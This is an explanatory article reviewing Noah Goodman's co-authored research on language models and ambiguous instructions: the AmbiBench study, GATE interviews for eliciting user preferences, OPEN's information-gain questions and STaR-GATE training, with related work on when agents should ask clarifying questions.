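# Noah Goodman's work on language models that ask people what they want

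## When an instruction leaves the task open

People who give a language model an instruction often leave out something that matters, and the model must then guess what they meant or ask them. Noah Goodman, a professor of psychology and computer science at Stanford University, has co-written three papers on this problem, mostly led by his students and collaborators. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) measures how well people and models work out an unclear task. In GATE (2023), a model interviews its user, and in STaR-GATE (2024), further training makes a model's questions more useful.

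Goodman took a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Texas at Austin in 2003 and entered cognitive science at MIT two years later. In 2010 he moved to Stanford, where he runs the Computation and Cognition Lab, and in 2024 he also became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to *Noah Goodman*, a profile on the website of the AI safety organisation LawZero. He is one of five founders of the startup humans&, according to eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*. His research combines behavioural experiments with formal models of reasoning. The 2022 paper takes the same approach, giving people and models the same puzzles and comparing both with an ideal reasoner.

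### Unclear tasks and unclear inputs

A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model. It can hold an instruction, labelled examples (inputs paired with the answers the user wants), or both. A model can pick up a pattern from these examples without any change to its internal settings. Fine-tuning changes those settings by training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Training on human feedback is one kind of fine-tuning. People write or rate answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the sort they rate highly.

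Everything the user has supplied about the task, in whatever form, is the specification. Task ambiguity means that more than one task fits it.

With task ambiguity, the inputs may be clear, but it is unclear what the user wants done with them. This differs from a clear task with an ambiguous input. Tamkin and colleagues give the example "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". Asking whom "her" refers to is a clear task, but the sentence doesn't contain the answer.

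An appendix to the paper gives an example closer to office work. A user wants commands that create storage buckets on Amazon's cloud service, and supplies two worked examples. Both are for people with Japanese names and put the bucket in a Japanese region. The next request is for Margaret Richards, and the examples don't settle whether every bucket goes in Japan or each goes near its owner. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 sometimes followed one reading and sometimes the other, and it moved the bucket out of Japan far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of the same origin almost eliminated the problem for other names of that origin. But the user has to notice the problem first, and a wrong region is easy to miss in a long command that otherwise works.

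### How AmbiBench works

To control the ambiguity, Tamkin and colleagues built AmbiBench, a set of six tasks in three pairs. (*AmbiBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, is unrelated.) In every task, a person or model reads a short sentence and labels it X or Y according to one of its features. Each sentence also has a second feature that could equally well decide the label.

| Example sentence | One feature | The other feature |
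|---|---|---|
| The duck is in the canyon. | animal or human | outdoors or indoors |
| He is in the museum with the rabbi. | religious or secular leader | "he" or "she" |
| Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio. | proper or common noun | negated or not |

An informative instruction names the feature that counts. A redacted one gives the output format but puts the words "category withheld" where the feature should be. (The choice of filler hardly matters. Two OpenAI models did equally well when the nonsense word "wug" stood there instead.)

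Suppose the first labelled sentence is "The duck is in the canyon" and the answer is X. Two rules fit this label, one for each feature. The subject rule gives X for animals and Y for humans, and the location rule gives X for outdoor places and Y for indoor ones. If the next sentence is "The director is in the museum", both rules give Y, so the user's answer of Y doesn't show which rule is right. More sentences about animals outdoors or humans indoors wouldn't either. "The hiker is in the meadow" is more useful because the subject rule gives Y and the location rule gives X, so the user's answer eliminates one of them.

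The instruction test uses this ambiguity. The prompt has two labelled sentences in which both features change together, then a third sentence in which they don't, so the reader can learn which rule to apply only from the instruction.

A second test replaces the informative instruction with a run of 20 sentences. The instruction stays redacted, and the right answer follows each sentence. Here the features vary independently and each value has probability 1/2, so the two surviving rules disagree about half of all new sentences. Each further sentence therefore removes one of the rules with probability 1/2, which gives

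P(both rules survive n labelled sentences) = (1/2)^(n−1).

That is 1/16 at n = 5 and about one in half a million at n = 20. These illustrative numbers do not come from the paper, but they are based on its method of drawing sentences.

The ceiling in this test is a Bayesian oracle, a hypothetical learner that performs at chance until the examples single out one task and answers perfectly after that. By the arithmetic above, it would get 75% of answers right after two labelled sentences and about 97% after five. An ideal learner could do slightly better than this ceiling early on, because two rules that still fit the examples often agree about the next sentence.

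### What people and models did

Each model received 720 prompts for each level of instruction and another 720 in the 20-sentence test. The human participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment service. They read the same text as the models and typed their answers. Each person answered only one prompt, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

The models date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current models. When the instruction was informative, people did better than any model and were perfect on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's largest feedback-trained models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close behind. The other models did relatively poorly, including davinci, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model without feedback training, and the smaller models with it, so neither size nor feedback training was enough alone. The human result comes from a small sample,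 though, as 33 people took this test, giving five or six answers per task.

With the redacted instruction, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected when the prompt doesn't indicate which task is intended. The exception was that people got every negation item right, although nothing in the prompt pointed to negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people. Such a bias helps in guessing what a user wants if the user shares it.

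On the 20-sentence test, the best feedback-trained models surprisingly beat the 96 human participants, who did about as well as curie, an OpenAI model with 6.7 billion parameters and no feedback training. Curie beat the far larger davinci. Feedback training hurt performance at curie's size but helped greatly at davinci's, so the results show no simple relationship between size and performance.

Tamkin and colleagues warned against calling the result superhuman. Their participants were one sample of people, who may have tired or lost focus over 20 near-identical sentences. Most spent four to eight minutes and did not seem to answer at random.

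All the models fell well short of the oracle. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) found a similar shortfall in a more artificial setting in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on synthetic sequences for which the ideal prediction can be computed exactly. The networks' predictions were furthest from the ideal near the start of a sequence, when many explanations still fitted. Larger networks came closer but still fell short. All the networks were small and had not been trained on ordinary language, so the parallel is only suggestive.

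### Training on ambiguous examples

OpenAI described feedback training as a way to make models follow instructions, but it also helped them infer a rule from examples. Some of the prompts in OpenAI's feedback data combined an instruction with a few examples. Tamkin and colleagues guessed that if some of those instructions were ambiguous, the model could have learned to use the examples to resolve the ambiguity. OpenAI had not released the data, so the researchers tested the idea indirectly by fine-tuning plain davinci on ambiguous prompts of their own.

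They trained on four of the six tasks and tested on the remaining pair, then repeated this for each pair. For instance, a model fine-tuned on subjects, locations, leaders and pronouns was tested on proper nouns and negation. The training set had 272 examples, 68 per task, and each example was a prompt containing 4 to 20 labelled sentences.

That was enough to close the gap to text-davinci-002 on all three pairs of unseen tasks. The fine-tuned models appeared to do better over the first eight sentences.

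As a control, Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci again on the same kinds of sentence, but varied only one feature within each prompt. For example, the places might be indoors or outdoors while every subject was human. This left nothing to disambiguate, and the model did not improve. So, at least in this setting, the earlier improvement came from the ambiguity in the training data and not just from practice with such sentences.

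It is unclear how far this result generalizes, because the test prompts used new features but kept the same layout of two features, two letters and a rule linking them. Davinci may have learned the fairly specific habit of checking which of two varying features tracks the label. The experiment also shows only that ambiguous examples *could* explain text-davinci-002's advantage. Finding out whether they do would require data that only OpenAI could inspect.

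The sentences all come from templates, which gives tight control over the ambiguity, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that such a controlled study leaves out much of the messiness of real requests. They also list as a limitation that each test has only two candidate tasks, whereas real specifications can leave any number open. The number of tasks may be a smaller problem than features that vary together. If a thousand features varied independently, eleven labelled sentences would still leave only about one wrong rule on average, but the features in users' examples rarely vary independently. In the bucket case, name and region went together, so a hundred more customers with Japanese names would not have settled which one mattered.

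### Guess, request examples, or ask

AmbiBench tests what a model can infer from what the user has already given, without letting it ask for more. Outside the benchmark, the model has three options.

When an instruction leaves the task open, a model can guess, and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) still mostly do. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) resembles AmbiBench but covers data science. It hides the name of the column to predict and adds a plausible decoy. Five agents chose the wrong column on 39–63% of tasks, roughly as often as if they had picked between the two at random, and never flagged the ambiguity. In *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), success fell from 76.5% on fully specified tasks to between 0 and 34% when the user's goal, context or constraints were unclear or missing. Those figures are somewhat harsh, because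 an agent that stopped to ask got no reply, and the 0% comes from tasks whose restrictions nobody had stated. Still, agents asked for clarification in only about one run in ten under three of the four software frameworks tested.

The second option is to request more labelled examples. This works when the new examples distinguish between the candidate tasks. By the arithmetic above, a randomly drawn AmbiBench sentence does so only half the time, and the user has to label it either way.

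The model can also ask a question. "Is it the animal or the place that counts?" would settle an AmbiBench task in one answer. To ask it, the model must recognize that two tasks fit and describe the difference, which was difficult for models in 2022. Tamkin and colleagues showed the two best models 20 examples, then asked them to name the withheld category. The models sometimes succeeded with religious leaders and proper nouns, but struggled with the other features even where they classified well.

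A model may also notice that a question is ambiguous and still not ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten somewhat older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most could often recognise an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity. When told to answer the same questions, they nearly always did so without asking for clarification. The model that asked most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

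Agents do better when they ask. One truthful answer recovered much of the lost performance in Stoisser and colleagues' tests. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted two pieces of information from tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had always solved within three tries. Its success rate fell to 39%, then rose to about 81% once it could question a simulated user. But every question interrupts somebody, and the agents were poor judges of when that was worth it. In Pu and colleagues' trials, GPT-5.2 asked too much and the Gemini models too little. Stoisser and colleagues' agents asked about tasks that were already clear when the prompt encouraged questions, and went back to guessing when it told them to hold back.

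## Having a model interview the user

In generative active task elicitation (GATE), the model always questions the user, so it doesn't have to decide when to interrupt. The transcript of the answers becomes the specification. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin et al., 2025) describes the method and a test of it with 388 people. Belinda Li and Alex Tamkin contributed equally, and Goodman is one of the other two authors.

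Elicitation means getting a person to reveal their preferences through questions, examples or a written description. It is hard partly because people can't foresee every case that will matter. Someone who says they like tennis articles might follow the professional tour or might want to improve their own serve.

### Four ways to specify a task

Li and colleagues sort methods by two properties. The first is whether the method is passive, meaning the user supplies everything at once, or interactive, meaning the next request can depend on earlier answers. The second is whether the user labels examples or writes free-form text.

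| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Supervised learning | Active learning |
| Free-form text | Prompting | GATE |

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that the user has labelled. In active learning, the model picks the next example for the user to label, usually from a fixed pool. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), which Goodman also co-wrote, found that models already trained on large datasets needed up to five times fewer labels when they chose the examples they were least sure about. Models without that earlier training did no better, or did worse, when they chose.

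Text can express more than labels, but only if people manage to write it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write a prompt describing how they choose. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of their later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the prompts. Two past choices predicted later ones as well as a prompt did. Prompts that a model wrote for the same task did about as well as the full set of choices, so the problem seems to be people's writing rather than text itself. GATE still uses text, but the model chooses what the user should write about.

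Li and colleagues express the aim as a quantity to make as small as possible:

E[ α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s)) ]

Here f stands for the user's own judgments, s is the specification, and f̂(s) is the model's prediction of those judgments after reading s. C(s) is the user's effort, such as the number of words typed. A is the mismatch between f and f̂(s), averaged over new cases. The weights α and β set how much C and A count, and E is the average over users and the specifications they might give.

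Li and colleagues did not minimise this quantity in their experiments. They gave everyone five minutes and compared the mismatch, so the weights were not used. They also didn't try to optimise the questions. Later work on two systems, OPEN and STaR-GATE, tried to do this in different ways.

### How the interview works

OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the questions. Before each one, it received the interview so far and a description of the aim, such as learning what topics a user likes to read about. It had to write the question whose answer would reveal the most beyond what earlier questions had covered. Yes-or-no and open-ended questions also had to be short and free of unexplained jargon. In interviews about articles, GPT-4 was also told to aim for breadth and never treat an answer as complete.

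The quality of the interview depends on the model's own judgment about what to ask, because the procedure doesn't have it list candidate questions and estimate how informative each would be.

Li and colleagues tested three kinds of question:

- Invented cases for the user to label. The model might make up an article about fusion cuisine and ask whether the user would read it. A case is concrete and may be one the user had never considered, but a bare yes or no to it doesn't reveal the reason.
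- Yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" These cover a whole category and are still easy to answer. The model has to guess which categories are worth asking about.
- Open-ended questions. The model might ask what hobbies someone has and what draws them to those hobbies. One answer can cover a lot of ground, but the question can also be too broad or too hard to answer.

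Users could reply however they liked, so the three kinds overlapped in practice. In an interview excerpted in the first version of the paper (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), a participant had to judge an invented case about stealing bread from a large company to feed a family. They replied that stealing to feed the family would be fine but stealing to get back at the company would not, which gave the model a general rule as well as a judgment of that case.

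In early experiments, Li and colleagues also let people talk freely with the model. It repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the user's latest remark and lost track of the task. Restricting the model to one kind of question mostly controlled these problems.

After the interview, GPT-4 received the whole transcript and a new case, and estimated the probability that the user would say yes. This step involved no fine-tuning, since the transcript went into the prompt, where a user's own description would otherwise go.

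### The experiment

The participants were English speakers from Prolific, plus some computer science students for the email task. Each person took part in one domain with one method, which left 19 to 31 people per group. After up to five minutes of elicitation, they judged every test case in their domain:

- 16 newspaper and magazine articles, each with its source, title and a short description. Would they like to read it?
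- 28 scenarios in which somebody steals a loaf of bread. Is it morally permissible?
- 54 strings of text. Does each look like a reasonably well-formatted email address?

The email test was about people's intuitions rather than the official standard. If a user wrongly rejected a valid address, the correct prediction was that the user would reject it.

People disagreed enough for elicitation to be useful. Li and colleagues measured the disagreement on each question in bits, where 0 means everyone gave the same answer and 1 means an even split. The average was 0.77, which corresponds to a split of about 77 to 23.

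In every domain, one comparison group wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. The article domain had two more comparison groups, because only there was a large pool of real examples available. One group labelled articles drawn at random from a Microsoft collection of 160,000. The other labelled a varied selection, which the software made by grouping similar articles into 15 clusters and drawing from each cluster in turn. Li and colleagues call this active learning, but as they describe it, the order doesn't depend on the user's answers. That makes it a weaker comparison than the name suggests, although they found little difference between it and two other selection strategies in trials where a language model played the user.

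The main measure is p(correct), the probability that the model assigns to the user's actual answer. If the model puts the chance of a yes at 0.8, p(correct) is 0.8 when the user says yes and 0.2 when the user says no. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the mismatch in the formula above equals 1 − p(correct).

Li and colleagues also wanted to reward methods that learn quickly. After each minute, they measured the gain in p(correct) compared with no interaction, then took the area under the curve of these gains. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

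| Gain after minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Method B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Both methods end with the same gain, but A scores higher because the model would have served the user better at any earlier stopping point. The sum roughly approximates the area. The measured time includes only the user's time, not the wait for GPT-4 to respond, so the interviews look slightly better than they would in real use, where people have to wait.

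p(correct) also rewards confidence. Suppose a user likes 70% of articles of some kind. A model that reports 0.7 for each of them scores 0.58 on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that always reports 1 scores 0.70. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second measure, AUROC, which depends only on whether the model ranks the cases a user accepts above those the user rejects. The overall pattern held, but the gains were smaller, particularly for open-ended questions, and much noisier.

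### Results by domain

GATE did best on articles, where open-ended questions beat written paragraphs and both kinds of labelling by statistically significant margins. On the moral scenarios, all three kinds of question did significantly better than no interaction, but open-ended questions only matched written paragraphs.

In the email results, open-ended questions significantly beat written paragraphs, but only invented cases significantly beat no interaction at all. These results can both be true because the paragraphs made predictions slightly worse than no interaction did. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that open-ended questions gain 0.03, paragraphs lose 0.02, and a gap must exceed 0.04 to be significant. The 0.05 gap between questions and paragraphs is then significant, but the 0.03 gap between questions and no interaction isn't.

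The loss from written paragraphs may be noise, but some people also described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted "user@domain.edu".

Interviews can contain the same kind of error. Li and colleagues later had a newer model, GPT-4o, make the predictions from the transcripts. The article result held, but open-ended questions fell behind on email. One user had answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain a period after the @ sign. GPT-4o then predicted that this user would reject an ordinary address with a period there, while GPT-4 correctly predicted that they would accept it. The email result therefore depends partly on how literally the predicting model takes a careless answer, so I would give it less weight than the article result.

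The advantage also shrank with time. After the full five minutes, GATE was generally still ahead, but often not significantly. Li and colleagues conclude that the interviews reach a good level sooner and then stop improving, so further questions may not be worth the user's time. Because the groups were small, the experiment could also have missed a modest lasting difference.

It is less clear which kind of question is best. The 2025 version of the paper emphasises open-ended questions. The first version, which also reports 388 participants, singles out yes-or-no questions because they did better than written paragraphs in every domain, though not significantly in the moral one.

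To see whether the method depended on GPT-4, Li and colleagues repeated part of the article experiment with Mixtral, an open-source model. It did about as well at asking questions and predicting answers, but it tended to keep asking about the first interest a user mentioned. After one person brought up post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about running as preparation for an emergency.

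Later work on social media feeds supports the article result. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe a feed they would like. A model then interviewed about half of them, and the rest wrote a second description using written hints about what to consider. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview and 29% preferred the one from their first description. Of those given hints, 33% preferred the feed from their second description and 28% the one from their first, so reminding people what to consider did not produce as large a preference for the new feed. Many who preferred their original feed to the interview's version found the latter too narrow or repetitive.

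GATE's moral result may depend on how closely the interview matches the test. Its interviews and test cases were both about stealing bread. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults for about an hour on ten broad psychological themes, then gave them 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted their answers with about 40% accuracy from the full transcript and 39% with no information about the person. For 85% of the errors, a second model found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives.

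### Effects on the user

Participants rated the mental demand of their task from 1 to 7. They generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so, especially when they only had to label cases or answer yes or no.

People who wrote paragraphs also overestimated how much they had covered. After they saw the test cases, their average rating of their own coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 in the article domain and from 5.4 to 4.8 in the moral domain. In the moral and email domains, where the difficult cases are less obvious, the interviews raised more points that users hadn't considered.

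An interview that raises new points could also change what people want. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the share of people who said yes to each test case after an interview with the share after writing a paragraph. They found similar shares and no sign of a shift. The check is fairly weak because nobody judged the cases before the interview, and if some people moved towards yes and others towards no, the changes would cancel out.

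Other experiments have found that talking to a chatbot can shift people's values. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had people discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions not to recommend anything, but participants still put somewhat more weight on personal values, relative to social ones, than people who had read a fixed text. The effect had almost disappeared by the next task. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments did so, and the change lasted at least two weeks. Conversations with a control chatbot had no such effect. GATE's short questions are more like the control conversations than the persuasive ones, but Popowski and colleagues found that people who had been interviewed rated even the posts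 from their original description lower than other participants did. They suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted.

### Limits and risks

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were too small to settle some comparisons, and that all the participants were English speakers from the United States. They call the moral test very simplistic. Participants could also look back at their transcripts while judging the test cases, which may have made their judgments more consistent with their earlier answers. Li and colleagues told them to go with their intuition when it differed from those answers, but couldn't check whether they did.

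Li and colleagues expect the method to help people who have unusual preferences or find typing difficult. But a few answers can sometimes be enough to predict a wider range of personal characteristics, so the transcripts raise privacy concerns. Users may also put too much trust in the predictions of a model that has interviewed them. Li and colleagues did not test whether either risk is greater than with ordinary prompting. They advise designers of public systems to consider safeguards on who can specify the moral judgments a system applies.

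## Choosing and training better questions

Nothing in GATE measures whether a question was worth asking. If the model repeats itself or pursues something irrelevant, it gets no correction.

Ordinary feedback training may even discourage questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had models write the next reply in online conversations between people seeking and giving emotional support. The human supporters asked a follow-up question in 28% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 11%. To look for a cause, the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, to favour the answers that a set of synthetic ratings preferred. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of its replies to 16%, though the error margins overlap. The timing of its questions changed more clearly, matching the human supporters' timing less and less as training went on. In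 the training data, 14% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18% of the rejected ones.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised its question rate to 42%, well above the human rate, but it still often asked in the wrong places. Newer models rarely ask by default either. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), seven models each asked a question on at most 9% of requests with a vague intent.

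Goodman co-wrote two papers on improving the questions that models ask. OPEN calculates which question should be most informative, and STaR-GATE trains a model on questions that turned out to be useful.

### OPEN: calculating what to ask

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) combines GPT-4 with a much older statistical technique for designing experiments. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to the user, such as whether an article discusses science. The paper's system, OPEN, then represents the user's preferences as ten weights, one per feature, and keeps a probability distribution over those weights.

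If θ is the user's list of weights and φ(a) is the list of feature values for article a, the user's score for the article is θ·φ(a): each weight times its feature value, added up. The probability of choosing article a over article b is

P(a over b) = σ(θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(b)).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 1/2, and a large difference gives a probability near 0 or 1.

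Every question asks the user to choose between two kinds of article, each with two of the ten features. There are 45 ways to pick two features, and therefore 990 possible comparisons. OPEN picks the one with the highest expected information gain:

EIG(q) = H(answer) − E[H(answer given θ)]

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the user's answer. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the user's weights were known exactly. A question scores well if different possible users would answer it differently and each user's answer would be predictable from that user's weights.

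*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with made-up numbers for a game of guessing a famous person. Asking whether the person is European scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits, while asking whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits. The answer to the music question is almost as uncertain, but it would still be uncertain if you knew who the person was, so learning it does very little to help you identify them.

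GPT-4 turns the chosen comparison into an ordinary question and adds two invented articles as examples. After the user picks one, OPEN raises the probability of the weights that predicted this choice, then selects the next comparison.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with 39 to 48 people per condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between real New York Times articles in 15 pairs. As in GATE, the score was higher when gains came early, though it used accuracy instead of p(correct). OPEN beat both GATE's open-ended questions and comparisons that GPT-4 chose by itself. It also beat a version without GPT-4's wording, in which people had to work from the raw lists of features and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

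OPEN outperformed open-ended questions because of how it used people's answers. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than OPEN's comparisons. But given the same comparisons, OPEN's statistical model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did, by enough for OPEN to outperform open-ended questions overall. That model can't read free-form replies, so Handa and colleagues couldn't combine it with open-ended questions.

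OPEN's drawback is that it uses a fixed set of features and a single form of question. For articles, the features were ten broad topics such as "Sports and Recreation". Someone who follows professional tennis and someone who wants to improve their own serve could end up with the same weight on sport, and no question comparing these topics would tell them apart.

BED-LLM replaces the fixed list with a language model that proposes possible answers to whatever it is trying to find out, discards those that conflict with earlier replies, and proposes several candidate questions. The system then asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In 20 Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over ordinary prompting. However, choosing each question takes many model calls.

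### STaR-GATE: training on useful questions

Training a model to ask good questions could avoid that calculation. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) adapts an earlier method, STaR (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Goodman co-wrote both papers. In STaR, the researchers had a model reason through problems with known answers, then fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The fine-tuned model produced the reasoning for the next round.

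A clarifying question has no right answer to check, so Andukuri and colleagues needed another measure of success. They score a conversation by how much easier it makes a good final answer to predict. Three models take part:

- The Oracle sees the user's request and a persona, which is a written description of an invented person. It writes the gold response, an answer tailored to that person.
- The Roleplayer is a simulated user. It also sees the persona, and answers questions in character.
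- The Questioner is the model in training. It sees the request but not the persona.

Each round of training then has four steps:

1. For each pairing of a request with a persona, the Questioner and the Roleplayer hold ten conversations of up to three turns. A turn is one question and its reply.
2. The original model, meaning the Questioner before any of this training, estimates how probable the gold response is after each conversation. The researchers keep the conversation that makes it most probable.
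3. The current Questioner reads that conversation and writes its own answer to the request.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the questions from step 1 and the answer from step 3. The result is the Questioner for the next round.

The fine-tuning leaves out the Roleplayer's replies, so the Questioner doesn't learn to talk like the user. As in STaR, each round of training starts from the original model but uses conversations from the improved one.

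The quantity to maximise is

J = Σ E[ log p_base(g | t, s) ],

summed over all pairings of a request t with a persona. Here g is the gold response for that pairing, s is a conversation, and p_base is the probability under the original model. E averages over the conversations that the Questioner and Roleplayer might have. Because p_base never changes, the Questioner can't raise its score by becoming better at predicting gold responses. The conversations have to improve.

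Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, and the persona is a vegetarian nurse who cooks after late shifts. The Oracle writes 120 words on a quick pasta with tomatoes and chickpeas. In one conversation, the Questioner asks about the user's favourite pasta shape and learns that it is penne. In another, it asks what the user avoids eating and how long they have to cook. It learns that they don't eat meat and want dinner within 20 minutes. These log probabilities are invented:

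| What the original model has read | Log probability of the gold response |
|---|---|
| The request alone | −150 |
| The request and the conversation about shape | −146 |
| The request and the conversation about diet and time | −122 |

The numbers are so low because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. With natural logarithms, a gap of 24 means that the whole recipe is about 26 billion times more probable given the conversation about diet and time than given the one about pasta shapes, but each word is only about 22% more probable on average. Only the first conversation goes into the training data.

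This selection only compares conversations with each other, so the best of ten poor ones is still used for training. In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2026) criticise the method for learning only from the best conversations and never penalising bad ones.

### Data and main result

The requests were 550 human queries from an open dataset, such as how to prepare for a job interview or what wine goes with steak. GPT-4 wrote 110 personas. Andukuri and colleagues made two training sets, each with 250 requests and 50 personas, and a test set with the remaining 50 requests and 10 personas. Pairing every request with every persona within each set gave 25,500 combinations, 500 of them in the test set. Training alternated between the two training sets, so the Questioner never generated conversations about the requests it had just trained on.

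The Questioner was Mistral's 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model, and the Roleplayer was the larger Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4 served as the Oracle.

On the test set, the gold responses became more probable with each round. Some of that increase could come from questions that help with any user, so the researchers also had the Roleplayer answer as a randomly chosen different persona. The gold responses still became more probable, but stayed much less probable than with the right persona, so the questions were drawing out information specific to the user.

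GPT-4 compared the final answers. It was given the persona, the request and two answers in random order, one from the trained model and one from the original. After two rounds of training, it chose the trained model's answer in 72% of comparisons. With about 300 comparisons, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the test used only ten personas.

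Dou and Liu's own run of STaR-GATE gave a similar figure of 74%. They had GPT-4 judge every pair in both orders, and the trained model won 82% of comparisons when its answer came first and 66% when it came second. GPT-4 evidently favours the first answer, but the trained model won most comparisons in either position.

### Which parts of the training matter

Andukuri and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. When they fine-tuned on the questions alone, without the self-written answers, the win rate fell over the rounds because the model lost the ability to answer. For example, one persona, Zara, is an astrophysicist who wants help preparing for a job interview. After she had described her background, the model asked how she planned to highlight her research experience when it should have given advice. The questions themselves were still good, since the gold responses were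 only slightly less probable after them than after the full method's questions.

Fine-tuning the Questioner on the gold responses, rather than on its own answers, lowered the win rate at first, and the rate then settled at 50%, no better than the original model. The gold responses came from the Oracle, GPT-4, which was the stronger model and had seen the user's whole persona, so they could mention things that never came up in the conversation. The Questioner apparently learned to include such details without having any way to know them. It told Zara that she was a writer and suggested that she practise with her pet python, Nimbus, though her persona mentions neither writing nor a python.

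The trained Questioner did somewhat worse with Roleplayers that weren't used in its training. With Mistral 7B as the simulated user, its win rate was 65% after two rounds of training. With Google's Gemma 7B, it peaked at 62% after one round. Andukuri and colleagues point out that these models may simply be worse at playing a part, but they also recommend training with several Roleplayers.

The method doesn't seem to need a much stronger model as its Oracle. In an exploratory test, Llama 3 8B reached a 65% win rate after one round when it was used for all three roles, compared with 66% when GPT-4 wrote the gold responses. This suggests that a model can learn from gold responses it wrote itself, as long as it was given the persona when writing them.

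The most telling experiment tests the trained model's questions separately from its answers. Andukuri and colleagues had the original model write final answers from the trained model's conversations, then compared them with the answers it wrote after its own conversations. If better questions were responsible for most of the improvement, the original model should have benefited from them too. Its win rate using the trained model's conversations rose to only 57% after two rounds, then fell back to 50% after the third. With about 300 comparisons, 57% is only just distinguishable from chance.

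Much of the gain in the 72% figure therefore seems to come from making better use of users' answers. Andukuri and colleagues explain that the original model never learned to use the conversation, because it wasn't trained to write responses that follow from one. This is plausible but slightly puzzling, since the original model wrote the responses used for training in the first round. Perhaps training on responses that followed the most informative conversations made the model rely more on what users said. It may also have learned a style that GPT-4 prefers, such as referring back to users' answers.

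The reverse experiment, in which the trained model answers from the original model's conversations, would help to settle this. If the trained model still won about 72% of comparisons, the better questions would be adding very little. Andukuri and colleagues don't report that test.

Other results suggest that asking and answering are separate skills. In Dou and Liu's experiments, the questions kept improving after the second round, but the answers didn't consistently improve. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) scores the two skills separately in question answering and identifies answering after clarification as the remaining bottleneck. Similarly, when OPEN was tested with real users, its statistical model learned more from the same replies than GPT-4 did.

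### When to stop asking

STaR-GATE does not teach the model when to stop asking questions. In training, the researchers set the length of each conversation at random, with one, two and three turns about equally common. The Questioner's prompt forbids it to answer the request and threatens it with a $2,000 charge if it does. The researchers end the questioning by repeating the user's request to prompt an answer.

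The model also doesn't learn when to skip its questions, because every training conversation begins with one, even when the request is "How do I get ahold of my Congressman." The method therefore doesn't address the problem Pu and colleagues found in GPT-5.2, which asked too many questions.

STaR-GATE's objective also leaves out the user's effort, which Li and colleagues' formula for GATE includes as C(s). With at most three turns and no penalty for long questions, training favors asking several things at once. In a single turn of one sample conversation, the trained model asked Zara about her professional background, her industry, her strengths and weaknesses, and what appealed to her about the company, even though its prompt called for "bite-sized" questions. Unlike a simulated user, a person might not answer all of that.

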